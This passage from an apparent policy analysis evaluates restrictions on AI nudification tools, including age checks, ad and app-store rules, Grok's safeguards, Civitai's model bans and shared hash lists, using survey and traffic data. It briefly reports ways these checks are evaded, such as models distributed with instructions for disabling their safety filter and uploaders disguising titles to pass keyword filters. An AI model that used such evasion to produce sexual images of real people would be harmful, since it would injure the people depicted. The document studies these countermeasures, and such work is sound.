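| | The adult pictured agreed | The adult pictured did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Adult user | Passes | Passes |
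| User under 18 | Refused | Refused |

The two columns are identical, so even a perfect age check would not distinguish a woman who edits her own photograph from a man who makes a nude image of his colleague. In Britain, the fined site could have met its age-check duty by checking ages and continuing to offer the same service. That gap has since narrowed. Making such an image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to make one, became an offence in February 2026, and supplying the tools became an offence in June.

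The most an age check can achieve depends on the share of abusive images that minors make. If that share is a and the check stops a fraction d of those images, the total falls by a × d. For example, with invented figures, the total would fall by 15% if minors made 30% of the images and the check stopped half of those. Nobody has a good estimate of a. Mantzarlis cites a survey for the United Nations children's agency, UNICEF, in which 1.2 million children across 11 countries said that someone had targeted them with a fake nude, but some of those responsible may have been adults.

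The case for age checks is strongest for school students, who can humiliate a classmate in an afternoon but may not bother to look for another tool if a check blocks them. Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, calls age checks "by no means a silver bullet" but thinks the extra friction will help.

So far, these rules have also cut off some adults, which their text doesn't require. The British site and the second group of Australian services withdrew from the UK and Australia respectively instead of checking ages. They may have expected age checks to drive away most of their customers, as happens to pornography sites, and people making fake nudes of someone they know have more reason than most to avoid showing identification. But the benefit of blocking adults lasts only while the operator stays away. When the first three Australian services returned with age checks, they complied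 with the code and adults could use them again.

### Advertising

Meta bans advertisements for nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram. By its own count, it removed more than 340,000 of them between November and January (KNTS, *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*). Meta has also sued at least one developer, but researchers have kept finding new advertisements.

Indicator found at least 11,336 ads for nudification tools on Meta's platforms between February 2026 and its latest audit, which was published more than a year after Meta promised new technology to detect them. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the ads but had not acted on the other 1,616.

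The 11,336 advertisements Indicator found and the 340,000 Meta removed don't show that Meta catches almost everything. The two counts cover different months, and Indicator found only the advertisements it knew how to look for. All of those had already appeared, whereas Meta's figure doesn't show how many advertisements ran before it removed them. Calculating a miss rate would require the total number that advertisers submitted, which nobody outside Meta could count.

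Indicator found that at least 5,909 of the advertisements, or 52%, promoted websites or publishers that it had already reported on and shared with Meta. Meta could have stopped these without sophisticated image recognition by comparing each new advertisement with a list of names. Advertisers would have changed names in response, so a list wouldn't have kept out all 5,909 permanently, but evading it would have taken some effort.

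Other advertisements are harder to catch. In one case that WIRED reported to Meta, most of the videos opened on a harmless picture, such as a beach, and then switched to explicit material. The account had run 32 advertisements for between five and 46 hours each, and Meta says most had ten views or fewer. The advertisements in Indicator's sample, by contrast, reached millions of users.

Katie Paul, who runs the Tech Transparency Project, argues that Meta could stop these advertisements before they appear but would lose money by doing so, particularly from Chinese resellers of advertising space. Meta told Indicator that criminals keep adapting their tactics and that it would act on the advertisements in Indicator's sample. Both could be right. The Project had traced thousands of advertisements to one large Chinese reseller, but only about 40 in the sample seemed connected to it, so dropping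 that firm would have removed few of the sampled advertisements.

Even a perfect filter would have little effect on the biggest sites, which get less than 3% of their visits from display advertising. Indicator found that the advertisements on Meta mostly promote smaller services, while the most popular ones rely on links from pornography sites and content creators, and seem to have many repeat customers. Some of the advertisements led to scams that took customers' money without delivering the promised nudes, and so didn't harm the people in the photographs.

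Free promotion on social media brought in more visits than display advertising. Over three months, YouTube sent 1.82 million visitors to the ten busiest sites and X sent 1.3 million, although both platforms prohibit directing people to harmful websites. The Institute found YouTube videos promoting particular tools, and TikTok users who said a service gave them free credits for each video they posted.

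### Search engines and payment firms

Ding and colleagues note that the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of the US states, has written to search engines and payment firms about these images. A letter can't force these companies to act, but both kinds matter more to the largest sites than display advertising does.

When the Institute searched Google, Bing and Yahoo in Britain using simple terms, the first page of results from each included links to the tools. Many led to articles ranking the "best" ones, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. People could therefore still find the tools through these articles if a search engine removed only the nudification sites.

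AI chatbots did better on the same task. The Institute asked six of them, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, for a list of nudification apps, and all six refused.

The busiest nudification sites get a quarter of their visits from unpaid search. They would lose those visits if search engines removed every result for the sites and nobody found another way in. The loss would probably be smaller at first, since some people would type the address or follow a link instead, but it could grow as fewer new users found the sites. In Australia, eSafety can order search engines to remove a service that doesn't comply with its demands, but it hasn't needed to in the cases it has described.

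Payment firms could do more harm to operators by cutting off the income that pays for servers and affiliates. But it isn't clear how much card companies still control. The Institute found Square named on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but didn't check whether the sites could take payments through them. Some card payments settle in cryptocurrency, and of the 28 sites that the Institute examined closely, at least four accepted Telegram's in-app currency, which users can buy through Apple and Google. One site recruited people to take customers' money through their personal payment accounts and pass it on.

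Each of these detours costs the operator something, and some customers will give up at an unfamiliar checkout. No study has measured how many.

### The Grok restrictions

Governments knew whom to press over Grok because it belongs to xAI, one of the best-known AI companies, whereas most nudification sites belong to companies that few people have heard of. According to a report cited in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, people used Grok to make an estimated 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children.

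On 14 January 2026, five days after limiting image-making to paying users, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothes in places where that is illegal (PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026)). The new restriction applied to all users, including paying ones, and covered bikinis and underwear, according to SpaceDaily's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026).

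By then Malaysia and Indonesia had become the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines followed on 16 January and lifted its ban five days later, after X explained how it was addressing the problem. Malaysia lifted its block after its regulator confirmed that X had added safeguards (ContentAsia, *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*). Indonesia has also lifted its block.

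No one has published figures on how many people in the three countries got around the blocks or what they used instead, and the blocks were too brief to show much about either question. They seem to have worked mainly by putting pressure on X, alongside investigations in California and elsewhere, and nobody can separate the two effects.

The evidence for the safeguards themselves is better, since Grok appeared to stop making such pictures after January. Requests also fell. The Institute found more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and the start of April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January, and only about 11% came from February and March combined.

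The fall in requests was probably also due in part to declining press coverage. Requests and coverage peaked at the same time, and some people must have tried the feature because they had just read about it.

In late March, after the fix, the Institute could still find sexualised pictures on X that Grok had made in December. It is also not known whether the people Grok refused went to nudification sites instead, because the Institute gives only the sites' average traffic from December to March, which hides any jump in mid-January.

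## Rules at the sites that host open-weight image models

A model hub can only decide which files to offer in the future. It can't alter or recall a file that someone has already downloaded, whereas xAI could change what Grok does.

### What a hub can do

A hosting site can delete a model, refuse an upload or ban the person who posted it. It can also label models, require users to sign in before downloading, or block visitors by country.

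Deleting a model from a hub ends new downloads there, while labeling it leaves the file available. Civitai, the most active hub for image models, sorts the pictures on its pages into five levels, from suitable for everyone to extremely explicit, which probably helps adults find explicit material as well as avoid it. A hub that requires users to sign in can close their accounts, but they keep the files they have downloaded. Country blocks have the same weaknesses here as on nudification sites. Civitai blocked British visitors on 25 July 2025, the day Britain's age-check duty took effect for sites where users post pornography.

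A hub can also filter pictures that people make on its own servers, but people who run a model on their own computers can choose not to use a filter. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 1,141 complete image models whose uploaders advertised them for uses that hubs restrict. Only 45 included the standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for switching it off.

### Before the rules changed

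Hawkins and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had counted almost 35,000 deepfake models, nearly all on Civitai. Almost 2,400 new ones appeared in December 2024 alone. Of the 2,804 uploaders, half had posted a single model, while one had posted 975. Of 2,081 models of identifiable people that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total with a different method. They counted 33,804 add-ons with Civitai's marker for real people in January 2025, or 15% of all add-ons on the site. After discarding uncertain cases and merging duplicates, they identified 8,243 different people.

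Civitai's rules at the time barred users from showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context" on the site, but not from uploading models of real people. An uploader could therefore comply by posting sample pictures of the person clothed, regardless of what other users did with the model after downloading it. Hugging Face, a hub for AI models of all kinds, had a stricter rule against content about people who hadn't explicitly consented. Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 deepfake models there, and none of the descriptions they read mentioned consent. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations.

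Checking uploads before publication seems to have worked better. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on either hub that was meant to make photorealistic pictures of children.

### April and May 2025

Civitai introduced stricter content rules on 23 April 2025 and removed all models of real people in May. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai presented the ban mainly as a way to comply with regulations and said less about the people in the pictures.

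Payment firms also put pressure on Civitai. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention that mainstream payment processors withdrew and that the company turned to cryptocurrency, but they don't say whether the withdrawal led to the new rules. Losing the processors would have hurt Civitai much more than the uploaders of celebrity models, who made very little from them. Users could tip uploaders in Civitai's virtual currency, and by the end of 2024 the tips for all 34,439 models came to about $1,500.

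One hub changed its rules on known dates while others did not, which makes a rough natural experiment, though other events near the April change complicate the comparison. The House voted on the TAKE IT DOWN Act five days after that change, and the site closure that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied came a week after the vote. The anonymous message board that several researchers use to track this material was also offline from 14 to 25 April.

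Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's forum comparison covers the same weeks, so the extra posts they measured came despite both Civitai's ban and the new law. The only hint of a decline was on one forum, where posts tagged as celebrity material dropped about 65 a week below the comparison. That drop was small enough to be chance, and users may have changed their tags.

### The next day

Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs for 99 keywords taken from the hubs' rules, then used GPT-5 to sort the results based on their descriptions. They identified 23,947 models posted up to May 2026. Civitai had 10,678 of them, and another 8,318 were on an archive that lists copies of models from other hubs and publishes no content rules.

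More new models appeared in April 2025 than in any other month, and 62% of them were on the archive. Of those on the archive, 79% had come from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai changed its rules.

Wang and colleagues don't give the number of models copied that day, but we can calculate a minimum from their percentages. Civitai itself gained 451 new models in April, which can't be more than the 38% of the month's total that weren't on the archive. The total was therefore at least 1,183, of which at least 732 were on the archive, and at least about 580 were copied on that single day.

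The near match in dates suggests that the new rules prompted the copying, although nobody has asked the people who did it. Wang and colleagues think the rules may have influenced which platform developers chose. Their other findings suggest that collectors did much of the copying. The archived copies that the researchers could trace came from only 424 accounts, and a third of the folders held more than 100 model files. Two folders contained the same 9,982 files. Collectors may not have made the models they saved, and the people who did may have stayed on Civitai.

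The number of new models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but this is weak evidence that the rules did nothing. The April rules applied to only the last week of that month, so the two months make a poor before-and-after comparison. Most of the models counted were sexual or copied copyrighted characters, and a ban on depicting real people doesn't cover either kind. The data also run to the end of May 2026, so if the researchers collected them then, the counts for both months omit any models that Civitai had already deleted.

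### What survived deletion

The archive still had 997 models that had disappeared from Civitai, or 12% of the archive's 8,318 models and 4% of all 23,947. Wang and colleagues describe the 997 as banned, though some uploaders may have removed their own models.

Wang and colleagues don't know how many models Civitai deleted, so they can't calculate how often a deleted model survives. They also don't say how many of the 997 depict real people.

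In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang studied persistence by starting from links shared on the anonymous message board in early 2026. They found 1,451 models their publishers described as sexually explicit, and 98.7% of the links led to a single archive. The original hub had deleted 63% of the models linked there at least once. This is much higher than 12%, but people have most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone, so the 63% applies to the models this community wanted, not to deleted models in general.

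Wagner and Cetinic cite press reports that about 5,000 deepfake models moved from Civitai to Hugging Face after the ban. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited these models. The 5,000 are about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, but they could include the most popular ones. The rest may not have moved anywhere, or may have moved to sites where nobody has counted them.

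Even a complete list of surviving copies wouldn't show how much people use them. The archive reports an average of 23,023 downloads per model, compared with 1,549 on Civitai, but it mostly links to files stored elsewhere, so it isn't clear which downloads that figure includes. Downloads also don't show how many pictures people made. People had downloaded celebrity models almost 15 million times before the ban, and Civitai's later deletions didn't remove those copies from their computers.

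### Who uses the files

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compares two places where people discuss making these images. It uses 282,154 comments from the anonymous message board and 78,308 posts and comments from six communities on a large discussion site, all from June to November 2025.

The two groups got their tools in different ways. People on the message board mostly shared and asked for models and LoRAs to run themselves. The model they mentioned most came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on the discussion site. About 90% of reactions to a shared LoRA were positive, while 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudification services were negative. On the discussion site, 3,683 posts and comments mentioned one of 54 commercial services, and two-thirds of these included a referral link, which typically earns the poster free credits. A hub's rules directly affect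 the message board users, but customers of the commercial services may never visit a hub, even if the service runs a model that came from one.

Mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources on the message board rose briefly in July and August 2025. Medeiros and colleagues think people may have moved there after Civitai's ban. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare these months with the period before it, and their June count covers only part of the month. Civitai also began blocking users in Britain in late July.

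Still, the ban inconvenienced some people. One user complained in July that members now had to make their own celebrity LoRAs in private, and that he couldn't find any for two of the women he wanted. Guides that members reposted in each new discussion linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women, a tiny fraction of what Civitai once offered, although the guides were surely not the only source.

A few people make much of the material. Cui, Wu and Zhang counted 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the message board in 41 days. Of these, 61 users who posted under a name had made 4,981 (21%), and one of those users had posted 780. About nine in ten posts on the board were anonymous, so the true concentration could be greater. These prolific producers probably keep their own copies of the models they need, so deleting a model from a hub should affect them less than newcomers.

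Newcomers can get help from experienced members. Medeiros and colleagues followed 71 named users who began by chatting or asking for things and later posted images of their own. Of these, 40 had previously exchanged messages with someone who shared instructions or files. The researchers conclude that disrupting these teachers could be a good way to intervene. They may be right, but they give no comparable figure for users who never began making images, so it's hard to know whether the teaching made the difference.

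### Famous and private targets

A ban on models of real people helps celebrities most, because they are the people strangers upload LoRAs of. The explicit models that people linked to on the message board included 864 LoRAs of particular people, covering 492 celebrities, nearly all of them women.

But three-quarters of the 16,876 requests on that board were for pictures of private individuals. People who abuse private individuals in this way increasingly don't need a LoRA, because some models can now edit a single photograph or turn it into a short video. According to detection software, one popular version of Stable Diffusion produced 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18% of those of other people. Cui, Wu and Zhang attribute the gap to the many celebrity add-ons available for that version.

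Add-ons that help users undress a private person in an image may not depict anyone in particular. In January 2025, one of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai had a name that referred to nudification, and users had downloaded it about 363,000 times. A rule about real people's likenesses wouldn't cover it, and the uploader could avoid a rule against advertising nudification by changing the name.

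### Lawful adult and artistic models

Nobody has measured how many lawful models the hubs have deleted. The count by Wang and colleagues at least shows what a broad rule would put at risk, because they included anything that any one of seven hubs restricts. (The archive has no rules to include.)

| What the model is for | Models, out of 23,947 | Hubs whose rules restrict it, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
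| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 | 3 |
| Explicit body parts or fetishes | 9,623 | 4 |
| Copyrighted characters and similar | 9,065 | 7 |
| Realistic sexual content | 5,934 | 3 |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 5 |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 | 4 |
| Real people's likenesses | 935 | 7 |

Many models belong to more than one row, so the last three rows together cover at most 2,989 models, or 12% of the total. Most of the rest make sexual pictures of invented people, which adults may legally view in many countries, or pictures of copyrighted characters. A hub that deleted everything on the list would remove about 25 other models for each one that depicts a real person.

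Comparing the 935 with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found also doesn't show how well Civitai's ban worked. A model that carries only an actress's name may contain none of the 99 keywords, and the language model missed some names that uploaders had disguised.

The language model also made mistakes in the other direction. In a sample of 500 models that two people also labelled, about 12% of the harmful uses it identified were wrong. Some errors affected uploaders who had tried to be responsible. One had warned users not to use a model for political manipulation, and the language model misclassified the warning as an advertisement for that use. It also treated a copyright disclaimer as evidence of copying. If a hub deleted models on this basis, uploaders would learn to leave the warnings out.

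Civitai's ban on all real people avoids most of these judgements, because a moderator has to decide only whether a model depicts someone real. The moderator doesn't have to guess the uploader's purpose, which courts will also struggle to establish. But the ban also removes models of people who agreed to be depicted, and models that users wanted for satire or ordinary portraits. Of the 2,081 models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 257 (12%) openly suggested sexual use, mostly because they depicted performers in pornography. The other 88% may include models that people used for sexual content, since Civitai's old rules gave uploaders a reason not to mention such uses, but nobody knows how many.

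If a hub automates its ban, a larger share of its deletions will also be mistakes as the banned models become rarer. Suppose its filter has the same 6% error rates as the hypothetical app-store filter. When models of real people make up 15% of the collection, as they did among Civitai's add-ons in January 2025, 27% of the filter's deletions are mistakes. Once the hub has removed most of these models and they make up 1%, 86% of deletions are mistakes. The hub would then need people to check the results, or a filter that looks only at new uploads from accounts with a record of violations.

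Country blocks cut off access to far more than models of real people. Civitai had already banned those models by the time it blocked British users in July 2025, so the block mainly cut off access to the site's other content. That January, the 30 most downloaded add-ons included many explicit ones, but also tools for correcting badly drawn hands, a style based on Chinese ink painting and another for line drawings.

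Some uploaders try to use another hub's moderation against copies of their models. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had pasted long strings of unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models. The developers said the phrases were there to deter theft, since a hub with strict political rules might automatically remove an unauthorised copy.

### A shared list of banned files

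When one hub deletes a model, the others don't automatically find out. Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share identifiers or hashes of models that break their rules, track the copies and tell one another about removals. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Identical files produce identical hashes, so hubs can compare lists without exchanging the files. A similar scheme for pictures, StopNCII, already lets people create hashes of their own intimate images, which participating platforms use to detect and block those images.

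A list of hashes would suit the way these models spread, because hubs copy from one another to enlarge their collections. Of the 23,947 models, 9,760 (41%) carried a notice that the hub had taken them from elsewhere. One hub had 806 such models, 749 of them from Civitai. A hub that records where a model came from could check whether the original has been removed, and why.

The archive probably wouldn't join, but Hugging Face might, and it stores the copies that about a quarter of the archive's entries point to. Four in five of the folders that hold these copies have no useful description, which gives users little reason to report them. Comparing hashes works without a description. It also catches files renamed to get past a keyword filter, which the uploaders of 66 models had tried to do by disguising words in their titles.

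The list could be useful beyond the hubs. Two companies that run image models for other firms' apps offered 3,930 of the models that Wang and colleagues had found. Deleting a model from a hub doesn't affect these companies' customers, because they don't need to download it. But the companies, unlike people who have already downloaded a model, can check their catalogues against the list and stop offering the models on it.

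Hubs would have to agree on what belongs on a shared list. All seven restrict models of real people, but only three restrict sexualised poses, so a list that didn't give reasons would spread the strictest hub's rules to the others. An artist whose model one hub deletes in error can now post it on another, but a shared list could block it from every hub at once, so artists would need a way to appeal. Web filters had the same problem when out-of-date entries stayed on their lists for years. Starting with models of real people would avoid most disputes about adult art, although the list would still need to record whether the people depicted consented.

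A hash identifies only exact copies of a file. Changing the file or merging it into a larger model produces a new hash, and 63 of the models that Wang and colleagues found were such mergers. The list of hashes also can't include a LoRA that nobody has uploaded, and guidance that Hawkins and colleagues found suggests that 20 photographs of a person are enough to make one.

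## What the earlier measurements predict for each restriction

Only the older restrictions come close to having a full set of measurements.

| Restriction | Over-blocking | Under-blocking | Circumvention | Net effect | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web filters | 1% to 23% of clean pages, across seven filter settings | 9% to 58% of adult pages | 86% to 95% of students at one school, many probably without knowing | No significant protection for teenagers in British homes | Stark; Turner; Przybylski and Nash |
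| Blocks on pirate sites | About 6% of 9.2 million popular domains in Spain, including some pirate sites | Not measured | About 12% of earlier visits to blocked British sites continued | Paid streaming rose 7% to 12% among users of the blocked sites | OONI; Danaher and colleagues |
| US age-verification laws | About 10% of adults' time at the top 25 sites | Not measured for minors; 49% of adults' time was at sites that ignored the laws | Up to 30% of adults' time at the top 25 sites | Adults' time fell by about 10%; minors' not measured | Brown and colleagues |
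| British age checks | Not measured | 4% of 701 children reached a site with no check | 39% of 11- to 17-year-olds had got round some kind of age check | Daily visitors fell by about a third, probably an overstatement | Ofcom; BMG Research |
| Bans on the tools | Not measured | Nine of the ten most popular sites still open in the EU on the first day | Not measured | Not measured | Mantzarlis |
| App-store rules | Not measured | 109 of 155 face-swap apps produced a nude | Not measured | Not measured | Daffalla and colleagues |
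| Action against websites and suppliers | Not measured | Meta had not acted on 1,616 of 11,336 advertisements | Not measured | Visits to ten tracked sites rose 4% in six months | Indicator |
| Grok's safeguards | Not measured | Apparently little on X after January | Not measured | Requests fell; use of other services not measured | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| Model hub rules | Not measured | 997 of one archive's 8,318 models had disappeared from Civitai | Not measured | No significant fall in forum posts | Wang and colleagues; Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro |

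Nobody has measured over-blocking for any of the five restrictions on nudification, or how many people each one has stopped from making these images. Any prediction has to rely on measurements of restrictions on pornography and piracy. It also needs an estimate of how much nudification each restriction could affect, which depends on who makes the images and where they get the tools.

### Who uses the tools

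Surveys disagree widely about how many teenagers have made these images. Thorn, a charity that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024, and 2% said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else (*Deepfake Nudes & Young People*, 2025). A year later, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and media, put the figure at 8% of 1,314 American teenagers (11% of boys and 4% of girls) in *Pornography and Sexual Content* (2026). Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) reports that 55% of 557 American teenagers had used a nudification tool to make at least one image.

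The three surveys asked different questions. Thorn asked only about images of other people, Common Sense Media included fictional characters, and Steel included teenagers who used the tools on photographs of themselves. Common Sense Media also asked about pictures of oneself, so including self-images can't explain the gap between 8% and 55%.

Steel's sample is a more likely reason. Parents could read the questions first, and only 967 of 9,098 agreed to let their child take part. Of the 936 respondents, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17. Steel excluded them, but so many wrong ages suggest that the panel wasn't reliably reaching the intended children. The 2% and 8% look more believable, though people tend to under-report this sort of thing. According to Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*, teenagers in focus groups thought Common Sense Media's numbers were about right or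 too low.

*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues of 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. The survey found that 3.2% had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of a real adult without permission. The rate was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The overall figure seems to be weighted by population, since a plain average would be about 4%. The most common reasons for making a deepfake were to try out the technology and to show off, but 22% of those who had made one said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation. The most common target was a current or former sexual partner.

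### How they find them

Of these surveys, only Thorn's gives figures for how people found the tools. Only 24 of its respondents had made an image, and they could give more than one answer.

| How the 24 found or got the tool | Share |
|---|---|
| Found it on social media | 71% |
| Found it through a search engine | 53% |
| Someone sent them a link | 25% |
| Downloaded it from their device's app store | 70% |
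| Didn't need to download anything | 30% |

With 24 people, the margin of error on the 70% is about 18 points either way. Some respondents named general programs such as Photoshop and Snapchat, so not all of these downloads were nudification apps. Advertising wasn't a separate answer, so a teenager who tapped an advertisement on Instagram would presumably have chosen social media.

Social media supplies less than 4% of visits to the ten busiest nudification sites, which differs sharply from Thorn's survey results. Thorn's respondents mostly used apps and were all under 21, which may explain some of the difference. The survey also covers how people discover a tool, while the traffic data count every visit, and a regular customer discovers a site once, perhaps on YouTube, and then returns many times by typing the address. Restrictions on search results and advertisements therefore mostly affect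 newcomers, while closing a site affects its regular customers as well.

A boy who can't find an app may only have to ask a friend who already has one. In Common Sense Media's survey, 13% of teenagers knew someone who had made AI sexual content.

### Applying the formula

Under the American age-verification laws, 51% of use was at sites that restricted access. Of that use, 21% stopped, 21% moved to other sites, and 59% continued, apparently through VPNs. The net reduction was therefore about 11% of total use.

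If 90% of use had been at restricting sites and people had stopped at the same rate, the reduction would have been about 19% instead of about 10%. If no unrestricted site had been left and everyone who moved had stopped instead, it would have been about 41%. The British fall of about a third, after all of the biggest sites had added checks, is between 19% and 41%, although it measures visitors rather than time.

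VPNs account for the remaining 59%, but they don't help when a service has closed at source, because there is nothing left to connect to. Those users would have to move to another service or stop. If they split as the others did, half of all use at a closed service would stop.

| Scenario | Share of use affected | Share of that use that stops | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laws, as measured | 51% | 21% | About 10% |
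| More sites restrict access | 90% | 21% | About 19% |
| All sites restrict access, and VPNs still work | 100% | Up to 41% | Up to 41% |
| Most services close at source | 90% | 50% | About 45% |

The predictions below use 21% as a low estimate of how many people stop and 50% as a high one. They are illustrations, since the 21% comes from adults watching pornography over eight weeks. That share would probably rise as more sites restricted access, because fewer alternatives would be left.

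### Predictions

Casual users upload a photograph to an app or website, often only a few times. Committed producers run open-weight models on their own computers, and some post hundreds of images. Regular paying customers of websites fall between the two, but for this purpose they are closer to casual users because they depend on somebody else's service.

| Restriction | Casual users | Committed producers |
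|---|---|---|
| App-store rules | Teenagers' use falls by 7% to 18% (low confidence) | No real change (high confidence) |
| Hosting and payment action against a few sites | No lasting change (moderate confidence) | No real change (high confidence) |
| Hosting action against most sites at once | Website use falls by 16% to 38% while the action lasts (low confidence) | Little change (moderate confidence) |
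| Hub rules against models of real people | Little change (moderate confidence) | Output falls by at most 5% to 9%, nearly all of it celebrity images (moderate confidence) |
| Age checks on websites | Total use falls by less than 8% (fairly high confidence); minors' use falls by 19% to 41% if nearly all sites comply (low confidence) | No real change (high confidence) |

Bans on the tools don't have their own row because they mostly work by making stores, hosts and operators act. A ban could also deter some users and developers directly, but nobody has measured that.

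**App-store rules.** In January 2026 Apple and Google each removed a little over half of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project had found. If 70% of teenagers' use goes through the stores and half of it is in apps that the stores remove or fix, the rules affect 35% of use. Multiplying that by 21% and 50% gives 7% and 18%. Confidence in these estimates is low because the 70% comes from 24 people. The stores might also catch a much smaller share of the apps that outside investigators haven't reported.

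Blocking search terms has probably helped already. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudification apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same search terms no longer brought them up in June. The Tech Transparency Project could still find apps in October by searching for everyday phrases. A teenager who types "nudify" may now give up, but blocking search terms doesn't affect one who already has a face-swap app for jokes.

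Requiring a nudity filter inside each app would affect that second teenager, but he'd have less reason to look for a replacement because he could still use the app for jokes. Filters should therefore reduce use more than removing apps from the stores does. Neither measure would affect committed producers, since they don't use the stores.

**Hosting and payment action.** The best reason to expect little from closing a few sites at a time is that the leading sites as a group didn't lose visits in the months after San Francisco's lawsuit had its first results.

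Suppliers could do much more by acting together. About three-quarters of the 181 sites that the Institute listed depend on Cloudflare or Vercel. If both companies dropped all of these sites at once, and the sites had three-quarters of the visits, website use would fall by 16% to 38%. The fall would shrink as operators moved to other hosts. Confidence in this estimate is low because no one has tried this on nudification sites.

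Payment firms can do less about the most casual users. Sites typically give away one to five images, so a boy who wants a single picture of a classmate may never have to pay. Refusing payments would mainly affect regular customers and the operators' income. It could still close some sites, because operators need income to cover the cost of the free images.

Action in a single country has a much smaller effect worldwide. Of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites over three months, 3.1 million, or about 2%, appeared to come from Britain. Even if all ten sites blocked Britain and nobody there used a VPN, about 98% of the visits could continue.

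**Hub rules.** Committed producers rely on open-weight models. On the anonymous message board studied in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, users made over 42% of the images with Stable Diffusion models and two-thirds of the videos with Wan, an open-weight video model. But the hubs' rules mostly cover add-ons for depicting real people, and strangers seldom upload add-ons for depicting private individuals.

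Celebrities were the subject of about a quarter of requests on that board and 44% of the images and videos. If a ban on real people's likenesses covered all of the celebrity material and stopped 21% of it, total output would fall by between 5% and 9%. The fall would be no larger than this, because many producers already have the files and an archive keeps copies of others. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no statistically significant fall in forum posts after Civitai's ban, which is consistent with a fall of this size or no fall at all.

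Medeiros and colleagues are more hopeful. They see Civitai's rule as evidence that a hosting service can act effectively, and think researchers can measure the results. They may be right about newcomers, who don't yet have a collection of models and would have to find someone to teach them. Casual users should see little change because they never visit a hub, although the services they use might lose a few models.

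The effect of **age checks** on total use depends on minors' share of that use. The surveys allow a crude estimate for the United States, which has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17 and 265 million adults. If 8% of the teenagers and 2.6% of the adults have made these images, teenagers are about 20% of the makers. With Thorn's figure of 1% for 13- to 17-year-olds, that share would be about 3%.

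Both estimates could be far off. The adult figure includes people who only shared or threatened to share an image, and the 8% includes teenagers who made pictures of fictional characters. Both are also based on counts of people, not pictures.

Age checks would cut total use by between 0.6% and 8% if they covered 90% to 100% of the sites minors use and cut minors' use by 19% to 41%. The effect today must be close to zero, because hardly any nudification sites check ages. Age checks on websites would also miss the teenagers who use apps.

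Age checks could have a small effect on total use but a large effect in schools, where many of the users are minors. This would be their most valuable effect, but it is also the least certain, because the American data cover only adults and no study has followed a group of children before and after a nudification site added a check.

### Where the comparison fails

The formula counts only use that a restriction can interrupt. Nothing the hub does next can affect people who have already downloaded an open-weight model, so their share of use affected is zero. Hardware partly limits what they can make, because making videos at home takes about three times as much graphics memory as making still images, but this limit will probably matter less as home computers improve.

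Nudification also has no lawful substitute, and the effect of that probably depends on the person's motive. People who wanted to try out the technology can try something else, so more of them may stop than in the American study. The 22% who wanted to ruin someone's reputation have no alternative product and may work harder than film pirates to get round a restriction.

A third difference is that one producer can harm many people, while one person watching pornography is one viewer. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 90 make two pictures each and ten make 100 each. If a restriction stops 36 of the 90, the number of users falls by 36% but the number of pictures falls by only 6%, from 1,180 to 1,108. So a restriction can look effective in surveys or traffic figures while most of the images are still made.

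Traffic figures can also understate a restriction's benefit. Common Sense Media describes boys at a New Jersey school who used a nudification app to make fake nudes of more than 30 girls. In Iowa, according to Fowler, boys used an "undressing" website on about 50 classmates. Medeiros and colleagues mention a North American case with more than 60 alleged victims. The boys in New Jersey and Iowa used ready-made services, as casual users do. An obstacle that put off one such group for an afternoon could protect dozens of people while barely changing the traffic figures.

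Nudification apps can also disguise themselves as harmless ones, while a pornography site has to look like one to attract visitors. Nobody can tell from a store's listings how many disguised apps it has missed, so the 50% in the app-store prediction could be far too high for apps that nobody has tested.

### Small obstacles or whack-a-mole

People who are optimistic about restrictions tend to think that small obstacles deter most users, so it doesn't matter much that a determined person can get round them. Making one of these images has been easy, and the ease is part of the attraction. A 17-year-old in one of Common Sense Media's focus groups described doing it "with no hurdles or anything you have to jump over". Another boy, aged 16, assumed that AI tools don't try to verify your identity, as some websites do. Most of the adults in Lin and colleagues' experiment didn't complete an identity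 check.

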